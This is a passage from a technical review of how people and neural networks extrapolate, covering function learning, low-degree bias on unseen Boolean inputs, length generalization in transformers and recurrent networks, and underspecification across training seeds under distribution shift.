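In *The Human Kernel*, Wilson, Dann and colleagues (2015) instead estimated the kernel from people's extrapolations. They treated different people's answers to the same problem as samples from one shared posterior, which they acknowledge is not entirely correct. In one experiment, 20 people extended six curves, one after another, drawn from a process in which distant points remain related. The kernel estimated from their answers related distant points even more strongly than the kernel that generated the curves, and the difference persisted after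 several curves. With a kernel of this type, extrapolations return to the average slowly.

In another experiment, 40 people extended a sawtooth after seeing only a small part of it. Wilson and colleagues sorted the answers into three groups, one of which continued the teeth. When they fitted a Gaussian process with a flexible kernel to the same points, its predictions quickly returned to the average. The kernel can represent many repeating patterns, but the fitted model did not continue this one from so little data. Curves sampled from the kernel estimated from that group's answers did continue the teeth. The experiment shows that some people can extend a pattern that a standard method fails to extend, but it does not show that people generally do.

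Simple kernels can also be combined to represent more complicated expectations. Adding a linear kernel and a periodic one describes a wave around a trend, and multiplying them describes a wave whose height grows. In 2017, Schulz, Tenenbaum and colleagues developed an account of human function learning based on such combinations. If people combine kernels, they need only a few simple patterns to continue many different curves. Such an account also covers the nonlinear extrapolation that Lucas and colleagues note people can learn, whereas EXAM always continues in a straight line.

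### Networks trained on many functions

A network can acquire a prior over functions through meta-learning, in which it trains on many small learning problems, each with its own function. After training, the network receives examples from a new function as input and predicts further values without changing its weights.

Segert and Cohen (2023), in *Beyond Transformers for Function Learning*, trained transformers in this way on lines, sine waves and smooth random curves. The transformers received 20 points from a curve and predicted the next 10 one at a time, adding each prediction to the input for the next. The researchers then added two biases taken from cognitive models.

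The first is a relational bottleneck, which gives the transformer the differences between pairs of outputs but not the outputs themselves. It predicts the difference between the next output and each earlier one, adds the earlier outputs back, and takes the median of the results. Raising every output by 100 leaves all the differences unchanged, so the forecast also rises by exactly 100. The second bias is an attention window, which reduces the influence of distant points at a rate learned in training. The mean squared errors were as follows:

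| Transformer | Lines | Sine waves | Smooth random curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.109 | 0.213 | 1.501 |
| With window | 0.368 | 0.056 | 0.810 |
| With bottleneck | 0.073 | 0.163 | 1.109 |
| With both | 0.069 | 0.085 | 1.063 |

Both biases lowered the overall error, but the window alone more than tripled the error on lines. It also made sine waves easier for the network than lines, the opposite of what psychologists find in people. A bias taken from a model of human behavior can improve a network's overall accuracy while making it less like people. The experiment had no human participants. Its test curves came from the same three families as the training curves, so it shows how the biases affect familiar types of function.

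In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025), Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues changed the training problems instead of the architecture. They had the language model Claude 2 invent about 10,000 realistic problems with one input, such as predicting a person's weight from the calories they consume, and generate numerical examples for each. About 75% of the resulting functions were linear, 12% exponential, 7% quadratic and 6% periodic. The linear functions mostly had positive slopes and passed close to the origin.

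A transformer meta-trained on these problems reproduced several patterns in how easily people learn functions. Its average squared error was 0.53 on rising lines and 0.93 on falling ones, and it did better on functions that only rise or only fall than on functions that change direction. When given examples from a line with inputs between 30 and 70, it underestimated the line's values outside that range, much as people had in an earlier experiment. Its predictions were also biased toward a line through zero.

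The researchers also compared the model trained on Claude's problems with one meta-trained on functions from the hand-made prior of Lucas and colleagues. Both models received data from scatter plots that people had extended by hand. The average squared difference from people's curves was 0.022 for the first model and 0.042 for the second. The choice of training functions therefore seems to explain part of the resemblance to people.

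### Language models as function learners

Large language models can also predict new values from a list of examples in a prompt. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion weights on functions drawn from Gaussian processes. With enough examples, the models' errors often approached those of a Gaussian process that used the correct kernel.

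To measure the models' bias, the researchers calculated how probable the models' predictions were under different kernels. For functions of one input, the predictions were most probable under a kernel that produces rough, jagged functions, whereas earlier experiments suggest that people favor smooth ones. The researchers report a flaw in this method. Rough kernels spread their predictions widely, so they give a fairly high probability to almost any answer, and even predictions from a Gaussian process with a smooth kernel looked more probable under the rough one. After a correction, smoother kernels sometimes fit the language models' predictions better, but the best fits were still kernels in which similarity falls off quickly with distance.

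With a radial basis function kernel, predictions outside the data return to the average sooner when similarity falls faster with distance. But the test inputs came from the same range as the examples, so the experiment doesn't show whether language models extrapolate this way. The bias was also easy to change. Additional training on smooth functions made the 8-billion-weight model's predictions more probable under smooth kernels.

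In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) asked language models to predict numbers from few or no examples, without writing out their reasoning. Even with no examples, a model's predictions could follow a straight line or steadily rise or fall, and the trend differed between models. These trends could persist for inputs as large as 10,000, far outside the main test range of −5 to 5. The models could not always describe these trends in words.

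Information in the prompt had an effect similar to that of prior knowledge in Byun's experiment. Naming the correct type of function moved the predictions toward it and improved their fit, while naming a wrong type made the predictions worse. A language model's extrapolation therefore depends on the wording of the question as well as the examples and training.

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) provides a closer comparison with people, although its task is forecasting a time series. It gives language models questions from an experiment in which people predicted future values of a random process. A fixed fraction of each deviation from the average carried over to the next step, and this fraction is called the persistence. If the persistence is 0.2 and the current value is 10 above the average, the best forecast for the next value is 2 above the average. People forecast as if the persistence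 were higher than it was, especially when it was low, and smaller language models made the same error.

The larger models, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were close to the best forecast in the short term but made human-like errors in the longer term. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results may not hold for current ones. The results do show that a model's resemblance to people can change with its size and with how far ahead it has to predict.

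Language models can also rely on rules more than people do. In the number game, players see a few numbers from an unknown set and judge which other numbers belong to it. The numbers 2, 8, 16 and 64 suggest powers of two, while 16, 19, 20 and 23 suggest numbers close to 20. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) found that people used both mathematical rules and similarity, while language models relied more on the rules. People could also generalize from a single example, but the models needed more.

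### Shared biases and shared outcomes

A person and a ReLU network may extend a parabola along nearly the same straight line for different reasons. Far enough from the data, the network can only continue in a straight line. People can extrapolate in other ways, since some students in DeLosh and colleagues' study followed the parabola and some participants in Wilson and colleagues' study continued a sawtooth. The shared straight line therefore isn't evidence that people and ReLU networks prefer the same functions.

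People clearly prefer rising lines to falling ones, but a ReLU network trained from standard random initialization by gradient descent with squared error has no such overall preference. If we flip the sign of every training label and of every initial weight and bias in the output layer, training produces exactly the same network with its output negated. The flipped starting weights are just as likely as the originals under standard initialization. A network would have to get a preference for rising lines from something else, such as pretraining.

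People and neural networks also differ in how confident they are when extrapolating. Yousefzadeh and Mollick cite experiments in which people were less confident when extrapolating than when interpolating, and their confidence was related to their accuracy. Far from its training data, a ReLU classifier's confidence increases along almost every ray, whether or not its predictions are correct.

The case for a shared bias is stronger for the model of Jagadish and colleagues, which matches people on several separate points, including the preference for rising lines and the tendency toward zero. The model's preferences come from its training problems, and Jagadish and colleagues argue that people's biases are likewise adapted to the relationships they meet in everyday life. They support this by comparing the invented problems with real datasets, and stress that the numerical answers represent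 true values rather than human guesses.

But Claude learned from text that people wrote, so its problems may also reflect what people believe about the world. The transformer could then match people because it has indirectly copied their expectations, even if those expectations come from somewhere else. Training the same transformer only on measured data, with no language model choosing the problems, would test the explanation better.

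The same uncertainty applies to language models. Akata and colleagues cite an earlier finding that GPT-3 favored steadily rising functions, a preference that resembles people's and may come from human-written text. But their own evidence on rough and smooth functions suggests that people and language models don't share a prior, at least for functions of one input. A language model may therefore share people's preference for rising functions but not their preference for smooth ones.

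## Which rule do networks follow on unseen bit patterns and longer sequences?

Smoothness and rising slopes describe functions whose inputs vary continuously, so they don't apply to strings of bits or other symbols, where nothing lies between one value and the next. For these inputs, researchers have proposed measuring a rule's simplicity by how many bits it multiplies together or by the length of the shortest program that computes it. In simple cases, we can work out what each measure predicts before training a network.

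### The degree of a Boolean rule

Suppose each bit is either 1 or −1. Every function of d such bits can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of monomials, which are products of different bits. The function's degree is the number of bits in its largest monomial. For example, the majority vote of three bits is (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2, which has degree 3.

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, trained networks on every input in one part of the input space and tested them on the rest. Different functions fit the training data perfectly, and errors on the rest come from which one the network learns, not from too little data in the first part.

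Suppose the label is x₁x₂, where each bit is 1 or −1, but x₁ is always 1 in training. The rule x₂ gives the same labels on the training data and has degree 1 instead of 2, so a network biased toward low degree learns x₂. This rule has the wrong sign whenever x₁ = −1. For example, at (−1, 1) it gives 1, but the correct label is −1.

Abbe and colleagues call the preferred function the minimum-degree interpolator. Among all functions that fit the training data, it has the smallest sum of squared coefficients on the highest-degree monomials, with ties settled at the next degree down, and so on. Exactly one function always meets this definition. Its values can lie outside the range of the labels. For example, if the label is x₁x₂ and only the combination (−1, −1) is missing from training, the minimum-degree interpolator is x₁ + x₂ − 1, which gives −3 at the missing combination, where the target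 is 1.

### Where the preference is proved

The most general proof is for random features models. These networks have one hidden layer, and training changes only the output weights, leaving the hidden weights at their random starting values. Such a model is linear in its trained weights, so gradient descent from zero finds the minimum-norm solution, as in the two-weight model.

That solution has low degree because products of many bits require a large sum of squared output weights. With d input bits and hidden weights of typical size 1/√d, a product of k particular bits makes up only a tiny part of each unit's output, so the sum needed to build it is of order dᵏ. In the frozen-bit example, every mixture (1 − a)x₂ + a·x₁x₂ fits the training data. Ignoring constant factors, the sum for each mixture is (1 − a)²d + a²d², which is smallest at a = 1/(d + 1). The correct rule, x₁x₂, then makes up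 about 6% of the mixture for 15 bits and 1% for 100.

Abbe and colleagues proved that the learned function approaches the minimum-degree interpolator as first the number of hidden units and then the number of bits grow, provided the target depends on a fixed number of bits. The bias toward low degree also depends on the activation function. If the units square their inputs, single bits and products of two bits are about equally easy to represent, so the model isn't biased toward either. With ReLU, the bias toward single bits is weaker but still present.

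The other proofs concern linear networks with one frozen bit, where the only choice is between a constant and the frozen bit. An ordinary linear model does not prefer the constant. If the label and x₁ are always 1, training from zero splits the label evenly between the bias and the weight on x₁, as in the two-weight model, so the prediction at x₁ = −1 is 0. In a linear network with two or more layers whose weights start close to zero, the final bias fits the constant before the frozen bit can contribute much. The final bias affects the output directly, while every other weight acts only through products with other small weights and so changes slowly at first. Abbe and colleagues proved this for diagonal networks and, under a condition on the starting weights, for two-layer fully connected networks. It is a conjecture for deeper fully connected networks.

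### What trained networks did

The evidence for transformers is experimental. In each layer of a transformer, every position in the sequence collects information from other positions through weighted averages called attention. Abbe and colleagues trained transformers on three target functions of 15 bits, allowing every position to attend to every other. All three learned functions were very close to the minimum-degree interpolator. The experiments tested an idea from *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (2022), which had proposed a low-degree bias for frozen bits. Ordinary feedforward networks followed this bias less strictly and kept part of the higher-degree rule, especially at large learning rates.

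The preference also explains a failure on longer problems. Parity is the product of all the bits, so it is 1 if the number of −1s is even and −1 if it is odd. Suppose training includes only strings with at most r entries of −1, which stand in for short inputs. For three bits and r = 1, the minimum-degree interpolator is 1 − 2m, where m is the number of −1s. This is correct for m = 0 and m = 1, but it gives −3 and −5 for m = 2 and m = 3, where the parities are 1 and −1. The interpolator extends a straight line in m, much as a ReLU network extends one in its input. For 15 bits and r = 10, the interpolator's average squared error is above one million. In experiments, a feedforward network gave less weight to the full 15-bit product when r was lower.

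Abbe and colleagues also used the preference by training first on strings with few −1s and then gradually allowing more. A feedforward network learned the parity of 30 bits this way. Without this ordering, the same network failed even with 100,000 examples.

### Where low degree fails as a predictor

Changing the attention pattern can remove the preference for the low-degree rule. Abbe and colleagues trained transformers without position encodings, in which each position attends only to itself and earlier ones, as in most language models. The target was x₀x₁, the product of the first two of 16 bits. When x₀ was frozen at 1 during training, the average learned function was 0.45x₁ + 0.55x₀x₁. At x₀ = −1 this equals −0.10x₁, which is nearly halfway between the low-degree rule's answer, x₁, and the target's, −x₁. When x₁ was frozen instead, the network learned the low-degree rule almost exactly.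 Adding position encodings reduced the largest coefficient on the higher-degree rule to 0.17.

The preference for low-degree rules can also disappear when nearly all the bits matter. A transformer trained on the parity of four bits, with one of them held fixed, almost recovered the full parity when the input contained only those four. With a few irrelevant bits added to the input, it learned the low-degree rule instead.

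Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, proved that random features models still learn a rule of minimum degree on inputs with more than two values if the hidden weights are scaled down toward zero. With the usual scaling, this can fail even when the target is constant. When trained to output 1 on data where x₁ was always 1, a model with ReLU units learned roughly 0.56 + 0.43x₁, close to the 0.5 + 0.5x₁ of an ordinary linear model, while one with sigmoid units learned almost exactly the constant 1.

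They also trained a transformer on the product x₁x₂ with inputs of −1, 0 or 1, where at least one of the two relevant inputs was always 1. The lowest-degree rule that fits is again x₁ + x₂ − 1. The transformer instead came close to (x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²)/2, which has degree 4. At all nine combinations of values, this polynomial equals the smaller of x₁ and x₂, so a rule can have a high degree and still be easy to describe. Transformers don't always learn this rule when it fits, however. It also fits the two-valued version of the task, where Abbe and colleagues' transformer learned x₁ + x₂ − 1.

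Pushkin and colleagues proved that random features models with the usual scaling regain the preference if the input values are encoded as evenly spaced points on a circle in the complex plane. The bits 1 and −1 are the simplest case of this encoding.

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, found another counterexample, this time with bits of 0 and 1. They trained a transformer to output 1 only if all 20 bits were 1, and kept the last five bits at 1 throughout training. The minimum-degree interpolator ignores those five bits, so it can't detect a zero among them, but the transformer detected every such zero in the test. Zhou and colleagues explain that searching the whole input for a zero is simpler for a transformer than searching only the first 15 positions.

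Abbe and colleagues reply that this is a boundary case because the target depends on every input bit. Their experiments with added bits support this, but the reply doesn't explain the degree-4 rule, since 13 of the 15 inputs in that experiment were irrelevant.

### Short programs for longer sequences

Zhou and colleagues measure simplicity by the length of a program in RASP-L, a small language modeled on the operations of a transformer. Each line produces a new sequence, either by changing each position separately or by collecting values at each position from those positions, up to and including it, that meet some condition. Each line needs at most one transformer layer. The language has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A program can compare two positions or move to a neighboring one, but can't do other arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the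 input.

A short program can copy a sequence of any length if the sequence has no repeated symbols. It finds the earlier occurrence of the current symbol and outputs the symbol that followed it. If symbols repeat, there can be several earlier occurrences, so the program has to track exact positions.

Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer is likely to handle inputs longer than those it was trained on if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length, and if no shorter program fits the training data but fails on longer inputs. They tested this with small transformers trained from scratch, using four tasks for which they could write a short program and three for which they could not.

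| Task | Short program? | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | Yes | Nearly perfect at length 150 after training up to 60 |
| Find the most frequent symbol | Yes | Median accuracy of 50% at length 60 after training up to 10 |
| Copy without repeated symbols | Yes | Perfect at length 50 after training up to 40 |
| Sort | Yes | Strong at length 50 after training up to 35 |
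| Copy with two repeating symbols | No | Failed |
| Add decimal numbers | No | No better than chance with 5 or more extra symbols |
| Parity | No | No better than chance with 5 or more extra symbols |

Earlier researchers had found that addition and parity were hard, so those two rows are weak evidence for the conjecture. Zhou and colleagues' more informative finding is that changing the format of a task changed the results. For addition, they labeled the digits with markers so that the network could match them without counting positions. They also had it write the answer from the last digit to the first, so that each carry depended only on the previous step. Most networks trained on more than 40 digits then added 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when a carry ran through the whole sum. Networks that had the markers but used the usual digit order failed on these long carries until the researchers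 included more of them in training.

Networks could learn parity once they wrote down the running parity after each 1. Every network trained on lengths up to 40 was perfectly accurate at length 50. But writing down intermediate steps lowered accuracy on the task of finding the most frequent symbol, as the conjecture predicts, when the researchers designed steps that seem natural to people but need a longer program.

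The conjecture is harder to apply to a new task, because failing to find a short program does not prove that none exists, and finding the shortest one may be computationally infeasible. Zhou and colleagues therefore can't determine in advance how varied the training data must be, or how far beyond the training length a network will succeed. Variety matters, since networks trained to count using sequences of a single length did not generalize to other lengths at all.

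### A provable version

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, replaced the informal conjecture with a theorem about an idealized learner. For each n, the learner keeps the transformers that accept inputs up to length n and are correct on every input up to length n/2. It then picks one that is nearly the simplest, measured by the number of layers, the size and precision of the weights, and the amount of attention between distant positions.

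The theorem covers rules that a single transformer can follow at all lengths while using position only through a pattern that repeats with a fixed period and through links between nearby positions. For any such rule, the learner is correct up to length n once n is large enough. This is because the limit on complexity leaves only finitely many algorithms, and each wrong one fails on some input. Once the training data is long enough to include those inputs, only correct algorithms remain.

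The theorem does not give that length, and it assumes a perfect fit to all shorter inputs. Ordinary training has no explicit penalty on distant attention, although Huang and colleagues argue that the usual initialization of wide networks has a similar effect. Later theoretical work, including *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) and *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026), studies bounds on the required length.

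Under Huang and colleagues' test, a rule qualifies if it can be written in C-RASP, a language whose programs count positions that meet a condition and then add, subtract or compare the counts. For example, a program for majority counts the 1s and the 0s and compares the totals. Parity requires determining whether a count is odd, and the researchers proved that no C-RASP program can do this. A program can recognize strings made up of an even number of a's if it can distinguish odd positions from even ones, but not without position information.

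They also proved that copying arbitrary strings is outside the theorem's class. For any rule in the class, the information about the first half of an input needed to process the second half takes at most a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. Copying requires every symbol, so doubling the length doubles the information needed, but raises the limit for a rule in the class by only a constant amount. A similar argument rules out addition of arbitrarily long numbers.

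Huang and colleagues trained transformers on sequences up to length 50 and tested them on lengths from 101 to 150. They used 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognize. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that none exists for the other four. The transformers generalized to the longer strings only on the 13 with programs. One of the four they failed on looks especially easy, since the task is to accept a string of a, b and e if its last symbol other than e is b. The results on eight algorithmic tasks also matched the theory.

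These predictions come from proofs and programs rather than a network's results, but earlier experiments had already shown that transformers struggled with some of the 17 languages. The researchers also tried different training settings until one worked well up to length 100, so a success shows only that some setting generalizes. The failures are stronger evidence because they occurred despite this search.

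### Recurrent networks and memory

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates an internal state. Cohen-Karlik, Ben David and colleagues studied a linear version in *On the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Temporal Extrapolation* (2022). The new state is A times the old state plus B times the new input, and the output is C times the state, so an input from j steps ago affects the output with strength CAʲB. The target output depends only on the latest input, so these strengths should be zero except at j = 0. Training on sequences of length k makes these strengths zero for j = 1 to k − 1 but does not constrain them at longer delays.

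If the training sequence length k is larger than the number d of values in the state, a network that fits the training data exactly and gives zero weight to inputs at short delays must also give them zero weight at all longer delays. Otherwise, some exact fits fail on longer sequences. For example, a network's state could have 30 slots in a ring, with each input entering at the first slot and moving one slot along at every step, and the output reading the first slot. This network is correct up to length 30, so it fits training sequences of length 5 exactly, but from length 31 onward it also adds the input from 30 steps earlier.

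Cohen-Karlik and colleagues proved that gradient descent avoids such solutions if A starts out symmetric and B and C start with the same values. The proof also assumes that k is at least 3, that the latest input has a positive effect, and that training reaches an exact fit. Gradient descent keeps A symmetric and the values of B and C equal, so the effect at delay j is a sum of terms u²λʲ, where λ is the factor by which A scales one direction of the state and u is how strongly the input and output connect to that direction. At delay 2, no term can be negative, so if the total is zero, every term is zero. Each direction then has u = 0 or λ = 0, which makes the effect zero at all longer delays too. A may still have directions with nonzero λ, but the input and output are not connected to them.

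An almost exact fit to short sequences is not enough to ensure accuracy on longer ones. If u² = 0.001 and λ = 2, the effect is only 0.004 at delay 2 but about 33 at delay 15. In experiments, however, networks with ordinary, nonsymmetric starting weights also extrapolated well. Linear networks and two common nonlinear designs, LSTM and GRU, were trained on sequences of length 5 and tested up to length 15. All three extrapolated, even when the target itself had some memory. Adding wrong labels for later steps during training produced networks of the same designs that fit the short sequences but failed on longer ones, so the architecture alone did not ensure extrapolation.

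### Architecture and grammar class

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, tested whether the type of memory a task needs predicts which architectures will generalize to longer inputs. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks formal languages by the machine required to recognize them. Regular languages need only a fixed number of states. Context-free languages need a stack, where only the top item is accessible, and context-sensitive languages need a tape that the machine can read and write anywhere. Parity is a regular task, and reversing a string is a context-free one.

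Across 20,910 trained models and 15 tasks, simple recurrent networks and transformers failed to generalize on tasks above the regular level of the Chomsky hierarchy. LSTMs generalized on regular tasks and on tasks that need a counter. Only recurrent networks with an added stack or tape generalized on context-free and context-sensitive tasks. For some architectures, more data and longer training did not help, even though the models could fit the training sequences perfectly.

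The Chomsky hierarchy suits recurrent networks better than transformers. Strings with equal numbers of a, b and c, in that order, are above the context-free level, yet Huang and colleagues give a C-RASP program that recognizes them and cite earlier experiments in which transformers succeeded at longer lengths. Transformers fail on parity, which is at the lowest level. Rocha and colleagues have a criterion of exact structure, and they consider the study by Delétang and colleagues close to meeting it. But ranking tasks by the memory they require can work for one architecture and mislead for another, because each architecture makes different operations easy.

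Delétang and colleagues scored each architecture by the best of ten training runs from different random initializations. This is a reasonable way to test whether an architecture can learn a rule that works on longer sequences, but it doesn't measure how often a single run learns one.

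## Do equally accurate models behave alike under distribution shift?

Training runs of the same architecture can differ a great deal on unfamiliar inputs even when their in-distribution accuracy is nearly identical. Scoring the architecture by the best of ten runs hides this variation. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with similar average loss on fresh data from the training distribution. This does no harm if the models also make the same predictions on the inputs they receive in use. If their predictions differ, engineers can't use an in-distribution test to choose between them.

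### Missing information and misleading information

A model can also fail after a shift because using the wrong feature makes it more accurate on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin lesion classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph doesn't show, so a model that ignores the ink would be less accurate on the training distribution. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. In an underspecified problem, by contrast, a model that would survive the shift is just as accurate in distribution as the models that fail, so training for accuracy doesn't favor it.

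If the failure is structural, separately trained copies of a model should all share it. D'Amour and colleagues therefore look for differences between copies as evidence of underspecification, and don't count a drop in average accuracy alone. But copies can agree even when the model is underspecified. For example, every run of the two-weight model that starts at zero ends at (1, 1), although infinitely many other weights fit the data equally well.

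### Two epidemics with the same beginning

A standard model of epidemics divides a population of N people into susceptible, infected and recovered. If S people are susceptible, the number of infections grows at a rate of βS/N − 1/D per day, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so the growth rate is close to β − 1/D. Early case counts determine this difference but not β and D individually, because many pairs of values produce the same difference.

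| | β = 0.5, D = 5 | β = 0.4, D = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Early growth per day | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Growth when 90% are still susceptible | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Share still susceptible when infections peak | 40% | 25% |
| Share infected at the peak | 23% | 40% |

Infections peak when the susceptible share falls to 1/(βD), because the growth rate is then zero. The share infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD). The two epidemics look alike until many people have been infected, but one then peaks at almost twice the height of the other.

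D'Amour and colleagues fitted this model to the early part of a simulated epidemic by gradient descent. The starting value of D determined which pair of parameter values the fit returned, and two of the fits predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. Since the simulated data came from the same model, a wrong model of the disease can't explain the failure. Epidemiologists address this by adding other evidence, such as measurements of how long patients carry the virus.

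### Random features and genetic risk scores

A network with more weights than training examples usually has many exact fits. D'Amour and colleagues studied this in random features models, where training changes only the output weights, using labels from a linear function. In the limit where the numbers of examples, input dimensions and hidden units grow in fixed proportions, any two random draws of the hidden weights give the same in-distribution error. But for each of the two models, adding a particular small vector to every test input greatly increases that model's error and hardly affects the other's. In the cases they plotted, the targeted model's error roughly tripled. The researchers needed to know a model's hidden weights to find its vector, so the result does not show how such models respond to ordinary shifts.

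Their next example involves an ordinary shift between groups of people. A polygenic risk score is a linear model that predicts a trait from many genetic variants. People often inherit certain variants together, so geneticists group these into clusters and use one variant from each. A variant that doesn't affect the trait can still predict it well if people usually inherit it with one that does. In another population, the two may occur together less often.

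D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores to predict pressure inside the eye, each using a different choice of variants from the clusters. They trained the scores on British participants in the UK Biobank, a large health database. The scores had similar errors on other British participants, but their errors varied far more on participants classed as non-British. The rank correlation between a score's errors in the two groups was only 0.135. The variants chosen by a standard software tool did slightly better than random choices on the British participants and no better on the non-British participants. The wider spread of errors in the non-British group is stronger evidence than the low rank correlation, because the ranking of nearly identical scores is partly noise.

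### Retraining with a different seed

To test deep networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model several times, changing only a small detail, usually the random seed (a number that fixes the random choices in a training run). After checking that the resulting models were about equally accurate in distribution, they gave them stress tests, which are evaluations on inputs chosen to reveal behavior that in-distribution accuracy does not show. They also checked whether in-distribution accuracy predicted the stress-test results, and whether those results differed between models by more than random error would produce.

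The experiment used 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers trained on ImageNet from different random seeds. It also used 30 versions of BiT, a much larger network pretrained on about 300 million images, each fine-tuned (trained further) on ImageNet. One stress test used severely distorted ImageNet images, and another, ObjectNet, used photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between runs in parentheses.

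| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 (0.11) | 86.2 (0.09) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The spread in accuracy between ResNet-50 runs was about 20 times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If the accuracies follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 runs would typically be about 11 percentage points apart on pixelated images and half a point apart on ordinary ones. Neither a run's accuracy on ImageNet nor its accuracy on other distortions reliably predicted how well it would do on a given distortion. Using a larger network and more pretraining data, as BiT does, raised accuracy everywhere, but the spread on images with altered contrast was more than twice as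 large for BiT as for ResNet-50.

The spread on ObjectNet was much smaller. Even so, two ResNet-50 runs gave different answers on 51% of its images, compared with 25% of the ImageNet images from the same classes. Some of this increase is unsurprising, because models that make more errors can disagree on more images.

The medical case concerns a classifier that detects eye damage from diabetes in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies from different seeds and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' AUC varied more on this camera than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of test images could not easily explain the whole difference. Two of the copies were almost equally well calibrated on the four familiar cameras, meaning that their predicted probabilities matched the observed rates of disease about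 equally closely. On the new camera, the same predicted probability corresponded to different rates of disease for the two copies.

### Language and speech models

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained transformer, 100 times on MNLI. In this dataset, the model decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. All runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top.

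On new MNLI examples, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two runs chose the same label 93.1% of the time on average. The researchers then tested the runs on pairs of sentences that share the same words but differ in structure. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that relies on overlapping words will answer that it does. On such pairs, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%.

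Guessing would give 50%, so even the best run had not reliably learned the difference between subject and object. For some other constructions, the seed hardly mattered. When the first sentence was passive, as in "The senators were helped by the managers", every run did badly, rejecting false conclusions such as "The senators helped the managers" at most 4% of the time. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end at many equally attractive solutions, and that stronger inductive biases or more representative training data could reduce the variation.

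The seed used in pretraining also affects how a model behaves. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT from five seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The correlation between the models' ratings and people's ratings ranged from 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers then measured how strongly each model associated professions with men or women. The correlation between these associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models.

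Seeds still have large effects in recent systems. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech-recognition model with 2 billion weights from six seeds. Every run started from the same weights, so the seed affected only the order of the data and dropout, which switches off random units during training. On new recordings from the training source, the runs' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the run with the lowest error on the training source had the highest error. For a version with 8 billion weights, trained from three seeds, error rates differed by up to 0.06 points on the training source and 2.66 points on Common Voice.

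The seed also affected the gaps in error rate between groups of speakers. In a second test, Black speakers had the highest error rate, and it varied by 4.68 points between seeds. The confidence interval for a single run, which reflects only the choice of test recordings, was 1.76 points wide. Training on 960 hours of more varied data instead of 460 hours reduced the seed's effect on such gaps, but going through the 460 hours three times did not.

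A finite test set can exaggerate differences between runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this sampling noise from real differences in accuracy, using 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of a smaller and a larger BERT. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points on an unlimited one. The larger model's standard deviation was 2.24 points on the test set and an estimated 2.08 on an unlimited one, so nearly all of its variation came from real differences between runs.

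Variation from training can exceed the uncertainty that researchers normally report. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), training variance between fine-tuned language models was about twice the sampling error of a benchmark with 1,000 questions. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) shows in simulations that such variance increases the evidence needed to establish that one medical-imaging model is better than another.

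### When in-distribution accuracy predicts accuracy under shift

Comparisons of many models seem to contradict these results. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor classifiers to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy under a shift against its in-distribution accuracy, using a probit scale on both axes. This scale replaces an accuracy p with the number z such that a standard Gaussian variable is below z with probability p, so 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes 1.645.

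On many shifts, the models fell almost exactly on a straight line when their accuracy on the shifted data was plotted against their in-distribution accuracy. In-distribution accuracy explained 99.5% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set, and 98.4% on satellite images from later years. Changing the architecture, the amount of training data or the length of training moved models along the line but seldom off it. Pretraining on other data sometimes produced a different line.

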